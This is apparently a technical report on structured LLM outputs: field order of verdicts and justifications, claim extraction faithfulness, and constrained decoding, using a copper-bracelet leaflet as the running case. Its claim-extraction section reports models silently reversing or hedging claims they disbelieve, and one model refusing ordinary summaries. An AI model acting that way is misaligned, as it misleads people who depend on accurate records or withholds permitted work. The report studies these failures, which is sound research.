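The closest controlled test to a verdict on the copper leaflet comes from Devasier, who had three models judge real-world claims from a benchmark called AVeriTeC. Each model received a claim together with evidence, set out as questions and answers, and returned JSON with a verdict of "True" or "False" and a short justification. Devasier ran every model in both orders on the benchmark's development set of 500 claims:

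| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with hidden reasoning | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Order made little difference, and Qwen3 did slightly better with the verdict first. Each figure comes from a single run. The largest gap is 2.8 points, and on a set of this size, two separate runs would have to differ by roughly four to six points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

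Llama's results are the only test of field order in an ordinary model that answers at once. Qwen3 reasoned before it wrote either field, and LLaDA is a diffusion model, which doesn't write from left to right. But Llama did badly at the task. In Devasier's test with flawed justifications, LLaDA judged 17.2% of the supported claims and 73.4% of the refuted ones correctly. Its overall accuracy was 57.3%, which implies that about 29% of the claims were supported. If the main test had the same mix, answering "False" every time would have scored about 71%. Llama scored close to that in both orders, so its results are weak evidence about models that can do the task.

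For the other two models, the task was fairly easy because the prompt already contained the evidence. Devasier also limited the justification to about 48 tokens, since longer ones often revealed the verdict. A model that had to weigh conflicting evidence at length might benefit more from writing its reasons first.

### A model that decides before it explains

LLaDA starts with a blank in every position and, in Devasier's setup, fills one blank at each step, choosing the token with the highest probability. The prompt therefore controls where the verdict appears in the record but not when the model chooses it. Devasier tracked the verdict across steps and found that LLaDA settled it within the first few, even when the justification came first in the record. Devasier attributes this to the simplicity of a task with only two possible verdicts.

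To test whether more deliberation would help, Devasier blocked the verdict until LLaDA had written a set share of the justification. Accuracy stayed at about 86% with a 25% delay, by which point the model had written little more than JSON's brackets and field names. It fell to 79.2% with a 50% delay and 71.9% with a 90% delay. At the 90% delay, at least about one in six of the verdicts that LLaDA had got right must have become wrong. Devasier calls this refinement drift, meaning that the model often has the right verdict early, then writes errors into the justification and reverses the verdict to match them.

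For example, one claim correctly dated Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court to 26 October 2020. The flawed justification gave the date as 26 September, and LLaDA judged the claim false, although the evidence contained no dates.

Ordinary models may be less prone to drift because they write a justification from first word to last, whereas LLaDA had to leave open a blank that it would normally have filled almost immediately. But in any model that writes the reason first, a bad reason can lead to a wrong verdict where the model would otherwise have been right.

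### Judges that do better with the verdict first

Language models often grade other models' answers, and are called judges when they do. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a judge's JSON record, with an explanation before the verdict, after it, or left out. The verdict was true or false, depending on whether an answer met a criterion such as telling the user to go to hospital. Two judges, the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, graded medical and scientific answers from two other models, which made eight combinations of judge, subject and answering model.

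Verdict-first had the highest accuracy of the three versions in five of the eight combinations. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three stronger models, not with human experts. The result is modest, because if all three versions were equally good and the combinations independent, a given version would come top in at least five about 9% of the time. The combinations aren't fully independent, since they share judges and questions. Compared with explanation-first, writing the verdict first made the judges more lenient, both towards answers that deserved credit and towards answers that didn't.

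The result for consistency was clearer. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of one of the judges, checked whether each explanation supported its verdict, and consistency was higher with the verdict first in seven of the eight combinations. A model that writes the later field to fit the earlier one would produce this pattern. Higher consistency doesn't imply better verdicts, because a wrong verdict with a matching explanation also counts as consistent. The verdict-first prompt also specified a brief justification, while the explanation-first prompt set no length, and a short text contains fewer statements that could contradict a verdict.

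Zhang and colleagues also used the judges' verdicts to train the models that wrote the answers. Verdict-first judging gave the highest average test score in 12 of 16 comparisons. In one, a model trained with the smaller judge scored 0.346 on science questions with verdict-first judging and 0.302 with explanation-first judging. When the judge gave no explanation, the model scored 0.340, so most of the gain came from having no text before the verdict. With the larger judge, the same model scored 0.334 in either order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then anchor its verdict on it, which would resemble the drift in LLaDA. When they repeated the training with a 7-billion-parameter model, verdict-first judging gave slightly higher scores in three of four comparisons but a lower score in the fourth, on medical questions (0.498 against 0.533).

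Older experiments suggest the opposite. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports that writing an analysis before a rating beat the reverse order on 85% of its metrics. Ratings written first didn't always match the reasons that followed, whereas Zhang and colleagues found better matches when the verdict came first. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), an early version of GPT-4 scored sets of dialogues with known faults, such as repetition. Its scores averaged 5.34 when it gave reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first. A verdict written first therefore isn't always lenient, though these averages don't show which order was more accurate.

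Models may not follow a particular order when only the prompt asks for it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models did not consistently follow an instruction to put the verdict at the end. Zhang and colleagues also used prompts to request a particular order, and any records that didn't follow it would make the comparison less clear.

### Where a written reason helps

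Lin found much larger gains from a written reason in the test with made-up categories. The 48 workplace messages, 12 per category, differed in how they were argued. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." gives a conclusion and then a reason. The labels were invented words such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model had to apply the definition in the schema instead of guessing a category from its name. Lin ran each condition five times, with the messages in a different order each time.

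Adding a required reason field before the label raised accuracy in all five configurations with room to improve:

| Model | Hidden reasoning | Label only | Reason, then label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | off | 77.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 80.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.7% | 99.2% |

Lin excluded GPT-5.4 with hidden reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from this comparison because they already scored 98% to 100% with the label alone.

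Lin added a field instead of swapping two, so no condition put the label before the reason. When a model writes from left to right, a reason written after the label can't change the label. That order should therefore score about the same as the label alone, unless mentioning a reason in the schema affects the label. If the two scores would be about the same, the gains of 15 to 24 points are a fair estimate of how much order would matter on this task. The set is small, so a 15-point gain is only about seven messages, but chance is unlikely to explain such large gains in every configuration.

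When there was no reason field, hidden reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 80% to 100%, but it didn't make up for the missing field in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet may have reasoned very little about messages that looked simple, but Lin's results can't confirm that.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, both with an explanation before the verdict and with the explanation removed. The models judged every pair twice, with the answers' positions swapped the second time. A consistent judge would prefer the same answer both times.

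On easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different strength, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B gave contradictory verdicts on 36% of these pairs, up from 22%. On hard pairs, where both answers came from the same model, seven judges became less consistent and six became more consistent. Qwen3-30B-A3B's contradiction rate rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%.

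The results only partly support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models depend more on the explanation for hard pairs. GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on hard pairs, improved without an explanation, while the more consistent Qwen3-235B-A22B got slightly worse. The experiment also can't show which verdicts were correct, since a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent.

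### Verdicts from undecided models

A model that must give its verdict in the first token may not have reached one yet. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested five small judge models with hidden reasoning off. The prompt told each model to name the better of two responses with a single character, such as X or Y. Each verdict was then obtained in two ways. The forced method took whichever of the two characters had the higher probability as the first token, even if the model would have started with a different word. The other method let the model write freely and took the verdict from its text.

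Pooled across five test conditions, there were 924 pairs of responses on which Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict. When the researchers swapped the two responses, the forced verdict stayed with the same position, and so switched to the other response, on 829 of these pairs (89.7%), compared with 47.5% when the model wrote first. In 827 of those 829 pairs, the forced verdict favored the first position. The forced verdict on these pairs thus depended almost entirely on the order of the responses, not on what they said.

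A developer who checked only accuracy could miss a strong bias, because the two methods' accuracy differed by less than one point in seven of ten test conditions and by 6.7 points at most. On the undecided pairs, the judges were close to chance even after writing freely, so forcing a verdict replaced one set of near-random answers with another.

A record about one leaflet has no second response to compare, but the model might still default to one verdict, such as the first that the schema lists, when none is clearly more likely. Villuri and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could by listing "true", "false" and "unclear" in different orders and comparing the verdicts.

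Even when a judge did start with a verdict letter, its reasoning sometimes ended in favor of the other letter. In checks of about 300 such pairs for each of four judges, this happened in 0% to 5.5% of cases. In a JSON record, the verdict field would already be complete, so the reason after it would contradict it.

A strict format can still put the explanation before the verdict, as the schema in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) did. With that schema, the share of one judge's verdicts that the software couldn't read fell from about 24% to almost none.

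### Why the results differ

A reason written first can correct a wrong verdict or spoil a right one. Let a be the accuracy of verdicts written first, r the share of the wrong ones that a prior reason would correct, and s the share of the right ones that it would spoil. With the reason first, accuracy becomes

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The reason helps only if (1 − a)r is larger than a × s. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 54% in Lin's test without a reason, r has to be only slightly larger than s. For Qwen3-8B, which scored 89.5% on AVeriTeC with the verdict first, r would have to be more than eight times s. A reason field can therefore raise accuracy a lot on a difficult task and not at all on an easy one, even if the reasons are equally good.

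The tasks also differ in how much the model needs to write out its reasons. In Lin's test, a model had to find the conclusion and the reason in a message, note their order, and match the result to an unfamiliar label. Devasier's claims came with evidence, and many only had to be compared with it. Villuri and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Qwen3-8B. It started with a verdict on every pair from a benchmark of short instructions, but on only 51% of pairs from a benchmark of technical questions that invite step-by-step work.

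Order should also matter less when a model decides before it writes the record, as Qwen3-8B may have done on AVeriTeC.

It is less clear whether weak models benefit from their own reasons. LLaDA's drift and the training results for the smaller judge suggest that poor reasons spoil good verdicts. But several weaker models in Feng and colleagues' experiment became much less consistent when they didn't write an explanation. Both could be true, because writing an explanation might reduce position bias but introduce factual errors.

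A current model probably recognises the copper leaflet's claim as a common myth, so moving the reason field should change few verdicts. A leaflet about the safe dose of a rarely used drug would be a better test, because the model might have to recall a limit, convert units and compare two numbers.

### When the earlier field is a restated claim

None of the experiments above tested a record with only two fields, a restated claim followed by a verdict. Restating the claim adds no evidence, so gains like those in Lin's test are unlikely, except perhaps on leaflets with several claims.

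Restating a claim could also make a model more likely to accept it. The claim would then appear in the model's own output as a plain assertion, and "true" might be a more probable next word than it would be after the leaflet alone. Any such effect is probably largest for claims on which the model is undecided, since position determined the verdict on those claims in Villuri and colleagues' test. These studies did not measure it, though other researchers may have.

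A test of this would have to measure more than accuracy. Suppose a model judges 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and accepts 80 of the true and 20 of the false. After restating each claim, it accepts 85 and 25. Accuracy is 80% both times, because five more correct verdicts on the true claims cancel five more mistakes on the false ones. A developer should therefore count acceptances separately for true and false claims, with hidden reasoning off. The developer should also compare claim-first and verdict-only records with records that start with neutral text of similar length, such as the leaflet's title and publisher. Otherwise, the developer couldn't distinguish the effect of restating the claim from the effect of writing anything at all before the verdict.

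The wording of the claim field could also matter. If the model writes "The leaflet says that copper bracelets cure arthritis", the verdict "true" is correct about the leaflet's contents but wrong about copper bracelets. Leaving out "The leaflet says that" removes the ambiguity but turns the field into a bare assertion, which a model may be more likely to accept. A developer can keep the attribution and avoid the ambiguity by stating in the verdict field's description that the verdict is about the bracelets.

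## Does the extracted claim change when the model has already judged it?

A model that has just written "false" might then misreport the claim it rejected. Models sometimes misreport claims they disbelieve even when nobody asks for a verdict. Two studies from 2026 disagree about how often this happens, with one finding almost no effect and the other a large one, probably because they used very different kinds of false statements.

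### Altered facts about Czech and Slovak history

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, gave nine models short sets of facts to turn into sentences. Each fact was a triple of subject, relation and object, such as a battle, "date" and a year. They used local Czech and Slovak facts, which models are less likely to have memorised. They also made a counterfactual version of most sets by swapping in other real names or values, and a fictional version by swapping in invented ones.

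The models were all open-weight, from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3.5 122B, with hidden reasoning off or at a low setting. They wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. Each model produced 11,388 texts, and another model, Kimi K3, scored them from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the triples.

On the 912 items that existed in all three versions, the average score was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. The 0.05-point penalty for counterfactual facts is tiny and may come from the judge, Kimi K3. On texts that people had also scored, Kimi K3 scored true facts 0.35 points higher than the human raters did but counterfactual ones only 0.16 points higher, a difference larger than the penalty.

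A model does not always judge a counterfactual triple to be false. When asked in separate calls to classify each input as factual, fictional or counterfactual, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the three smallest were close to chance. Five of the nine models scored lower on inputs they classified as counterfactual than on those they classified as factual, two scored higher, and two showed no clear difference.

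Kimi K3 also labelled the errors. The table gives the percentage of texts with each error, grouped by what the model had called the input, for the two largest and the three smallest models:

| Error | Large, "factual" | Large, "counterfactual" | Small, "factual" | Small, "counterfactual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added unsupported information | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Reversed a relation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
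| Left out a fact | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Gave a wrong relation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Gave a wrong name or value | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Used the wrong language or copied the triples | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20.6 | 34.6 |

The large models made few errors of any kind. The small models' differences are hard to interpret because the columns pool three models that used the labels very differently. One labeled 94% of its inputs factual.

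An ablation reran the experiment with one change to the prompt, which now told the models to treat every triple as authoritative and not to correct, hedge, refuse or add disclaimers. The average score fell by only 0.012, and nearly half the texts were identical to the originals. The new instruction may have added little because the original prompt already told the models to use only the given information and preserve every value. Such instructions didn't always work, though. When Llama 4 Scout received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, it wrote 1620, the real date.

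### False conclusions in research reports

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with claims that models have strong reasons to reject. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair were identical except for one claim, presented as the conclusion of a large study. In one pair, for example, the claims were that infants should sleep on their backs and that they should sleep on their stomachs.

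Twenty-two model versions from eight families each summarised every document in one sentence. Every model was less faithful to the documents it was expected to disbelieve, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The average gap was 30.7 points for health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes, and 16.8 points for plain factual errors and mathematics. It was about zero for contested questions in politics, history and science.

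This pattern suggests that models change a claim when they are confident it is wrong, which may explain why Kochelka and colleagues found so little effect. Their models often couldn't tell that an obscure local fact had been altered. Their task also differed, since a set of triples contains only the facts and gives a model less room to avoid them.

Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test with an extraction prompt that asked for the study's main conclusion exactly as stated, in the document's own language. Of their tasks, this is the closest to filling in a claim field. Extraction gave the smallest gap of any task for most of the open-weight models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

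More than half of Claude's failures in the summary test were outright refusals, which occurred on 19.4% of the disbelieved documents, so a gap of that size doesn't mean that it rewrote nearly half the claims. A refusal leaves a developer without a claim but doesn't misstate one. Tulu 3 70B, an open model, failed more dangerously after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On the health, science and stereotype documents, it reversed 46.9% of the disbelieved claims without any sign that it had done so.

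Preference training seems to cause much of the problem. Tulu 3 70B's overall gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points during that stage. When the researchers rebuilt the training pairs for a smaller model so that the faithful summary of a disbelieved document counted as the better answer, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

The scoring rules make some of these failures look worse than they would be in a claim field. They count "according to the document" as hedging, but a claim field that says "According to the leaflet, copper bracelets cure arthritis" still reports the claim accurately. This matters most for the study's test on 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models gave unfaithful summaries of 37% to 46% of the posts, mostly because they hedged. The test had no true versions of the posts for comparison, so the models might have hedged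 accurate posts almost as often.

Models can also be confident and wrong. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 7,300 questions on which a model repeatedly gave the same answer from memory, although accurate evidence contradicted it. If a model corrected a claim field from memory in such a case, it would replace a true claim with a false one.

### Source facts overwritten during compression

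Larger models know more, so they might be more likely to replace an unusual fact with a familiar one. *When Less is More* (2026) tested this with context compression, in which one model turns a text into a short series of numerical "memory" tokens and a second model reconstructs the text from them. In one example, the reconstruction changed "the white strawberry" to "the red strawberry".

The researchers trained compressors with between 0.6 billion and 90 billion parameters. They then compressed texts containing deliberately altered facts, such as Einstein's birth in France, and asked questions about the altered details. An answer counted as correct if it matched the altered text. Another set of questions tested whether the reconstruction preserved relations, such as who did what to whom. At the mildest compression, with one memory token for every four tokens of text, the scores were:

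| Compressor | Altered facts kept | Relations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The largest compressors kept fewer of the altered facts, even though their reconstructions matched the original wording at least as closely overall. But they also lost more of the relations, including those in ordinary web text that didn't contradict prior knowledge, where the score fell from 0.83 for Qwen3 0.6B to 0.60 for Qwen3 32B. Prior knowledge therefore can't explain the whole decline, and large compressors may preserve details less well in general.

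These results are weak evidence about claim fields, because a model that extracts a claim has the full leaflet in its context. The other two studies don't show a consistent effect of size either. Kochelka and colleagues found that larger models were generally more faithful. In Zahraei and colleagues' summary test, the gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for the 70B version, but for Tulu 3 before preference training, the larger model had a slightly smaller gap. How a model was trained probably matters more than its size.

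### Ways to distort a claim

If the leaflet reads "Copper bracelets cure arthritis", a claim field could misreport it in several ways:

| Distortion | Claim field |
|---|---|
| Correction | Copper bracelets do not cure arthritis. |
| Softening | Copper bracelets ease arthritis symptoms. |
| Added hedge | Copper bracelets may cure arthritis. |
| Omission | Many people with arthritis wear copper bracelets. |
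| Cause turned into correlation | People who wear copper bracelets have less arthritis. |

Softening changes what the bracelets supposedly do, while a hedge changes how certain the leaflet sounds. The omission reports another sentence from the leaflet and leaves out the promise of a cure. The last distortion drops the claim that the bracelets cause the improvement, which is easy to miss because the sentence still sounds favourable to them. *When Less is More* describes blurring causal relations into general associations as one way a fluent reconstruction can lose its source's meaning.

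A correction does the most damage to the health agency's records because it reverses the claim. Each hedge does less harm but is harder to notice, and the harm adds up if a model hedges most of the claims it disbelieves.

### Would a verdict written first make this worse?

If models already alter claims because they disbelieve them, having them state their verdict before they extract the claim could make them do so more often.

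The closest evidence comes from another part of Zahraei and colleagues' experiment, in which the models reasoned step by step about what the document claimed before summarising it. The gap in faithfulness between summaries of believed and disbelieved documents widened for 17 of the 22 models. Llama 3.1 70B summarised 69.6% of the disbelieved documents faithfully when it answered directly and 54.3% when it reasoned first.

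Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed even more. In 65% of its reasoning about disbelieved documents, it argued against reporting the claim on the grounds that the source was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. Only 10.3% of its summaries of those documents were faithful, down from 66.7%. Judging the source first seems to have made Claude suspicious of true claims as well, since its faithfulness to the documents it should have accepted also fell, from 99.0% to 42.4%.

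A verdict field might have a much weaker effect than several sentences arguing that a document is fake, because the single word "false" gives the model no reasons to reframe the document. The prompt also didn't ask for a verdict, and in all four Tulu 3 versions that had been through preference training, the gap narrowed when the model reasoned first.

The opposite argument is that a verdict field helps keep the claim accurate by giving the model a separate place for disagreement. Gemma 3 12B's results support this. When it summarised documents containing social stereotypes, it often repeated the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which Zahraei and colleagues counted as faithful. When they told it to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of its own, the disclaimers disappeared and faithfulness fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. A plain report of the claim also counted as faithful, so dropping the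 disclaimers could not by itself have lowered the score. With no separate place for disagreement, Gemma must have altered or avoided some of the claims.

This is an argument for including a verdict field whichever order the fields are in, but it may favour putting the verdict first. Once the model has written "false", the exact claim fits that verdict, while "Copper bracelets do not cure arthritis" would contradict it. In claim-first order, the model has to write the false sentence before rejecting it, although the schema shows that a verdict will follow. But a mistaken "true" in verdict-first order would make the model more likely to write a milder claim that is true.

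Giving the verdict first could therefore protect the extracted claim or distort it, and which happens might depend on whether the verdict is right. A current model would very probably call the copper leaflet false, and in that case the argument that the verdict protects the claim seems at least as strong as the argument that it distorts the claim.

### The missing test

Experiments on fact-checking come close to testing this but keep the order of judgment and evidence fixed. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), models judged whether a set of sentences supported or refuted a claim, and listed the sentences they had relied on. One version of the prompt told them to identify the relevant sentences first, but every version used the same JSON format, with the label before the list, so none made the models write the evidence first.

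*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) uses one prompt for a verdict with word-for-word quotations and a short explanation, and another for the verdict alone. The quotations resemble a claim field because the model has to copy them from a source. But only the first prompt calls for quotations, so comparing the two can't show the effect of putting the verdict before or after them.

We found no published experiment that swaps the order of the claim and verdict fields and scores the claims, so we don't know whether giving the verdict first changes how faithful the claims are to the source. We may have missed one in research on extracting claims together with stances, meaning whether a text supports or opposes something.

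### An experiment that would measure it

A suitable experiment would run the same leaflets through four conditions:

| Condition | What the model writes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | A claim | Shows how often the model distorts claims without a verdict field |
| Claim-first | A claim, then a verdict | Compared with claim only, shows the effect of expecting a verdict |
| Verdict-first | A verdict, then a claim | Compared with claim-first, shows the effect of order |
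| Separate calls | A claim in one call and a verdict in another | Shows what the model believes when it has no claim field to fill in |

For the last condition, the researchers could reuse the claims from the claim-only runs. The only new call would ask for a verdict on the leaflet's claim, which the researchers would word themselves. This independent verdict shows which claims the model disbelieves, which may not be the same as the claims that are false.

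Each leaflet should exist in a true and a false version that differ only in the claim. The true versions shouldn't all be negations of the false ones, as with "do not cure" and "cure", because models might make more mistakes with negation. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) has suitable statements. It takes 1,756 multiple-choice questions, each translated into several languages, and turns each question into one true statement and three false ones that differ only in the answer. Researchers would have to drop any statements on which the model has no firm view and place the rest in short documents.

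Let d be the share of claims that the model distorts in a given condition. The effect of order that is specific to false claims is

(d for false claims, verdict-first − d for false claims, claim-first) − (d for true claims, verdict-first − d for true claims, claim-first)

If writing the verdict first only makes the model less careful with every claim, the two brackets will be equal and the result zero. A positive result means verdict-first order does extra harm to false claims, and a negative one means it protects them. Researchers should repeat the calculation with claims grouped by the model's independent verdict.

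Raters should see the leaflet and the claim field but not the verdict or the field order, and should receive records from all conditions in random order. They may know that copper bracelets don't cure arthritis, but this would affect their ratings of both field orders equally. They should also record the type of distortion, since a single distortion rate would count an added "may" the same as a complete reversal.

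Using a model as the rater is cheaper but risky. Kochelka and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro score their texts, and its scores put the penalty for counterfactual facts at 0.18 points, more than three times Kimi K3's figure. When they told DeepSeek which inputs were counterfactual, its scores rose and its agreement with human raters fell. People should therefore check a sample from every condition, because a model rater can agree well with human raters on average and still be biased towards one condition.

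### A worked comparison

Suppose the experiment includes 400 leaflets with false claims, and the model processes each one in both orders. It distorts 22 claims only in verdict-first order and 8 only in claim-first order. It distorts the other 370 in both orders or in neither, so they don't show which order causes more distortion.

If order had no effect, each of the 30 differing leaflets would be equally likely to fall on either side, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, is

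p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 8)] / 2³⁰ = 2 × 8,656,937 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.016

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k leaflets from 30. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Zahraei and colleagues used an approximate form to compare their paired documents. A result this uneven would be unlikely if order made no difference.

The estimated effect is (22 − 8) / 400, or 3.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.8 to 6.2 points. For a health agency with 10,000 false leaflets, that would mean about 350 more distorted claims, with an interval from about 80 to 620. The experiment would therefore show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

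The pairing makes a large difference. Suppose the model also distorted 40 claims in both orders, bringing the totals to 62 with the verdict first and 48 with the claim first. A researcher who compared those totals as if they came from different leaflets would get a p-value of about 0.15 and might conclude that order doesn't matter.

Even with pairing, an experiment with 400 leaflets would have only about a 70% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05 if the true rates were exactly those in the example. The researchers would also need the results for the 400 true versions. If those split 10 to 9, the harm from writing the verdict first would be almost entirely confined to false claims. A split of 21 to 9 would suggest that writing the verdict first makes the model worse at copying any claim, whether or not the model believes it.

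## What does schema-constrained decoding do to a model's choices?

Constrained decoding acts on every token, so it can affect both the claim and the verdict, whichever comes first. Suppose a model has read the copper-bracelet leaflet and has written its record up to the opening quotation mark of the verdict. The schema permits only "true", "false" and "unclear". After blocking every token that can't start one of these, the decoding software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. With invented numbers, the step looks like this:

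| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| false | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| mostly | 0.25 | 0 |
| unclear | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| true | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Let h be the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, p(y | h) the model's probability for the next token y, and A(h) the set of tokens that the schema permits at this point. The software then uses the probabilities

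q(y | h) = p(y | h) / Z(h) if y is in A(h), and 0 otherwise

Z(h) is the sum of p(y | h) over all permitted tokens, which is 0.75 in the table. If Z(h) is close to 1, blocking changes almost nothing. If it is close to 0, the software has to choose among tokens to which the model assigned very low probabilities.

Blocking tokens at a single step doesn't change the ratios between the permitted tokens, so "false" stays six times as likely as "unclear." Over several steps, however, blocking can change the ratios between whole answers a lot.

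### From a schema to a list of permitted tokens

The grammar that the software compiles from a schema is a set of rules that generates every valid record and nothing else. The software can also use an automaton, which is a set of states with the permitted next tokens for each. For a claim-first record, leaving out spaces, the result amounts to a chain:

```
{  →  "claim"  →  :  →  any string  →  ,  →  "verdict"  →  :  →  "true" or "false" or "unclear"  →  }
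```

This chain also fixes the order of the keys. After the opening bracket, "claim" is the only valid key, so the model has to write it even if it would otherwise have started with "verdict". *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes a record with one "answer" field, where the grammar fixes every bracket, quotation mark and field name, and the model chooses only the answer. A grammar could also contain a second chain that starts with "verdict", and the model would then choose the order by writing the first key.

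Tokens don't always line up with keys and values, so the software also has to track unfinished words. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how two components share this work. The parser records which words and symbols are complete, and the lexer records how much of the current word the model has written. In the paper's example, the model is writing in a language for logical formulas and has written "bv" so far. The parser's state hasn't changed, but the lexer has narrowed the options to three operators that start with those letters.

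This tracking takes time. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that Outlines took 2.0–4.9 seconds on average to prepare a schema, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds for the most complex one. Outlines also slowed generation by 9–13% on four of five models. A leaflet record needs only a handful of grammar rules, and for simple grammars *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) found no significant slowdown, though it noted that the delay grows when a grammar has millions of rules.

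### How blocking can produce an unlikely verdict

Suppose another leaflet says that regular exercise eases arthritis pain, and the correct verdict is "true". In free text, the model would write "partly true" with probability 0.50, "partly false" with 0.05 and "true" with 0.45. The schema permits only "partly false" and "true". To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses an odd pair of options and treats each word as one token.

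The first word is "partly" with probability 0.55 and "true" with probability 0.45. Both can start a permitted verdict, so the software blocks neither. After "partly", the model would normally continue with "true" about 91% of the time (0.50 / 0.55). But "partly true" isn't a permitted verdict, so the software blocks "true", and every answer that starts with "partly" becomes "partly false".

The alternative is to discard "partly true" as a whole answer and rescale the other two. Their probabilities sum to 0.50, so each one doubles:

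| Verdict | Free text | Blocking at each step | Rescaling whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| partly true | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| partly false | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| true | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Step-by-step blocking makes "partly false" 11 times as likely as in free text, because the model has already written "partly" when the software blocks "true". With greedy decoding, the record would always contain "partly false", since "partly" is the more likely first word.

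A realistic schema can have the same fault. If it permits "true", "false" and "not proven", a model that starts to write "not true" will have to finish with "not proven". If it permits "unclear" and the model's vocabulary splits words after "un", the model could start to write "untrue" and end up with "unclear". Developers can reduce the risk by choosing verdicts that start differently and listing them in the prompt, so that the model is less likely to start an answer that the schema forbids.

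### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the goal as sampling valid outputs in proportion to the probabilities that the model gives them. This is the last column of the table. To get there one token at a time, the software would have to weight each permitted token by its prospects:

q*(y | h) ∝ p(y | h) × c(h, y)

Here c(h, y) is the probability that the model, writing freely after token y, would produce a valid output. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. In the exercise example, c is about 0.09 after "partly" and 1 after "true". Multiplying these values by the first-word probabilities gives 0.05 and 0.45, which rescale to 0.10 and 0.90. Ordinary blocking treats c as 1 for every permitted token, even when a valid output is unlikely to follow.

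Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem by asking Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, it succeeded about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only "00000" and five-digit strings starting with 1. The model chose 0 as its first digit roughly half the time, which left "00000" as the only valid string. Only 30% of the outputs ended in 1.

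Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that blocking and whole-answer rescaling agree only if every permitted token is equally likely to lead to a valid output. They measured the gap between the two methods for Qwen3-8B on small sets of valid JSON strings, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two methods give to any group of outputs. The gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It is 0.45 in the exercise example, so the invented numbers there aren't extreme. Nie and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct.

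*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes rejection sampling as drawing outputs repeatedly and discarding the invalid ones. This method gives the whole-answer probabilities exactly. A developer who requests a format and retries until the record fits the schema is using rejection sampling. It would take two attempts on average in the exercise example, but it can take far more if the model rarely produces valid output.

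For a verdict field with only a few permitted values, a developer with access to the model's probabilities can, in principle, easily make the correction by computing each complete verdict's probability and rescaling. Nie and colleagues consider exact correction practical for schemas made up mostly of fixed lists, but not for long free-text fields such as a claim.

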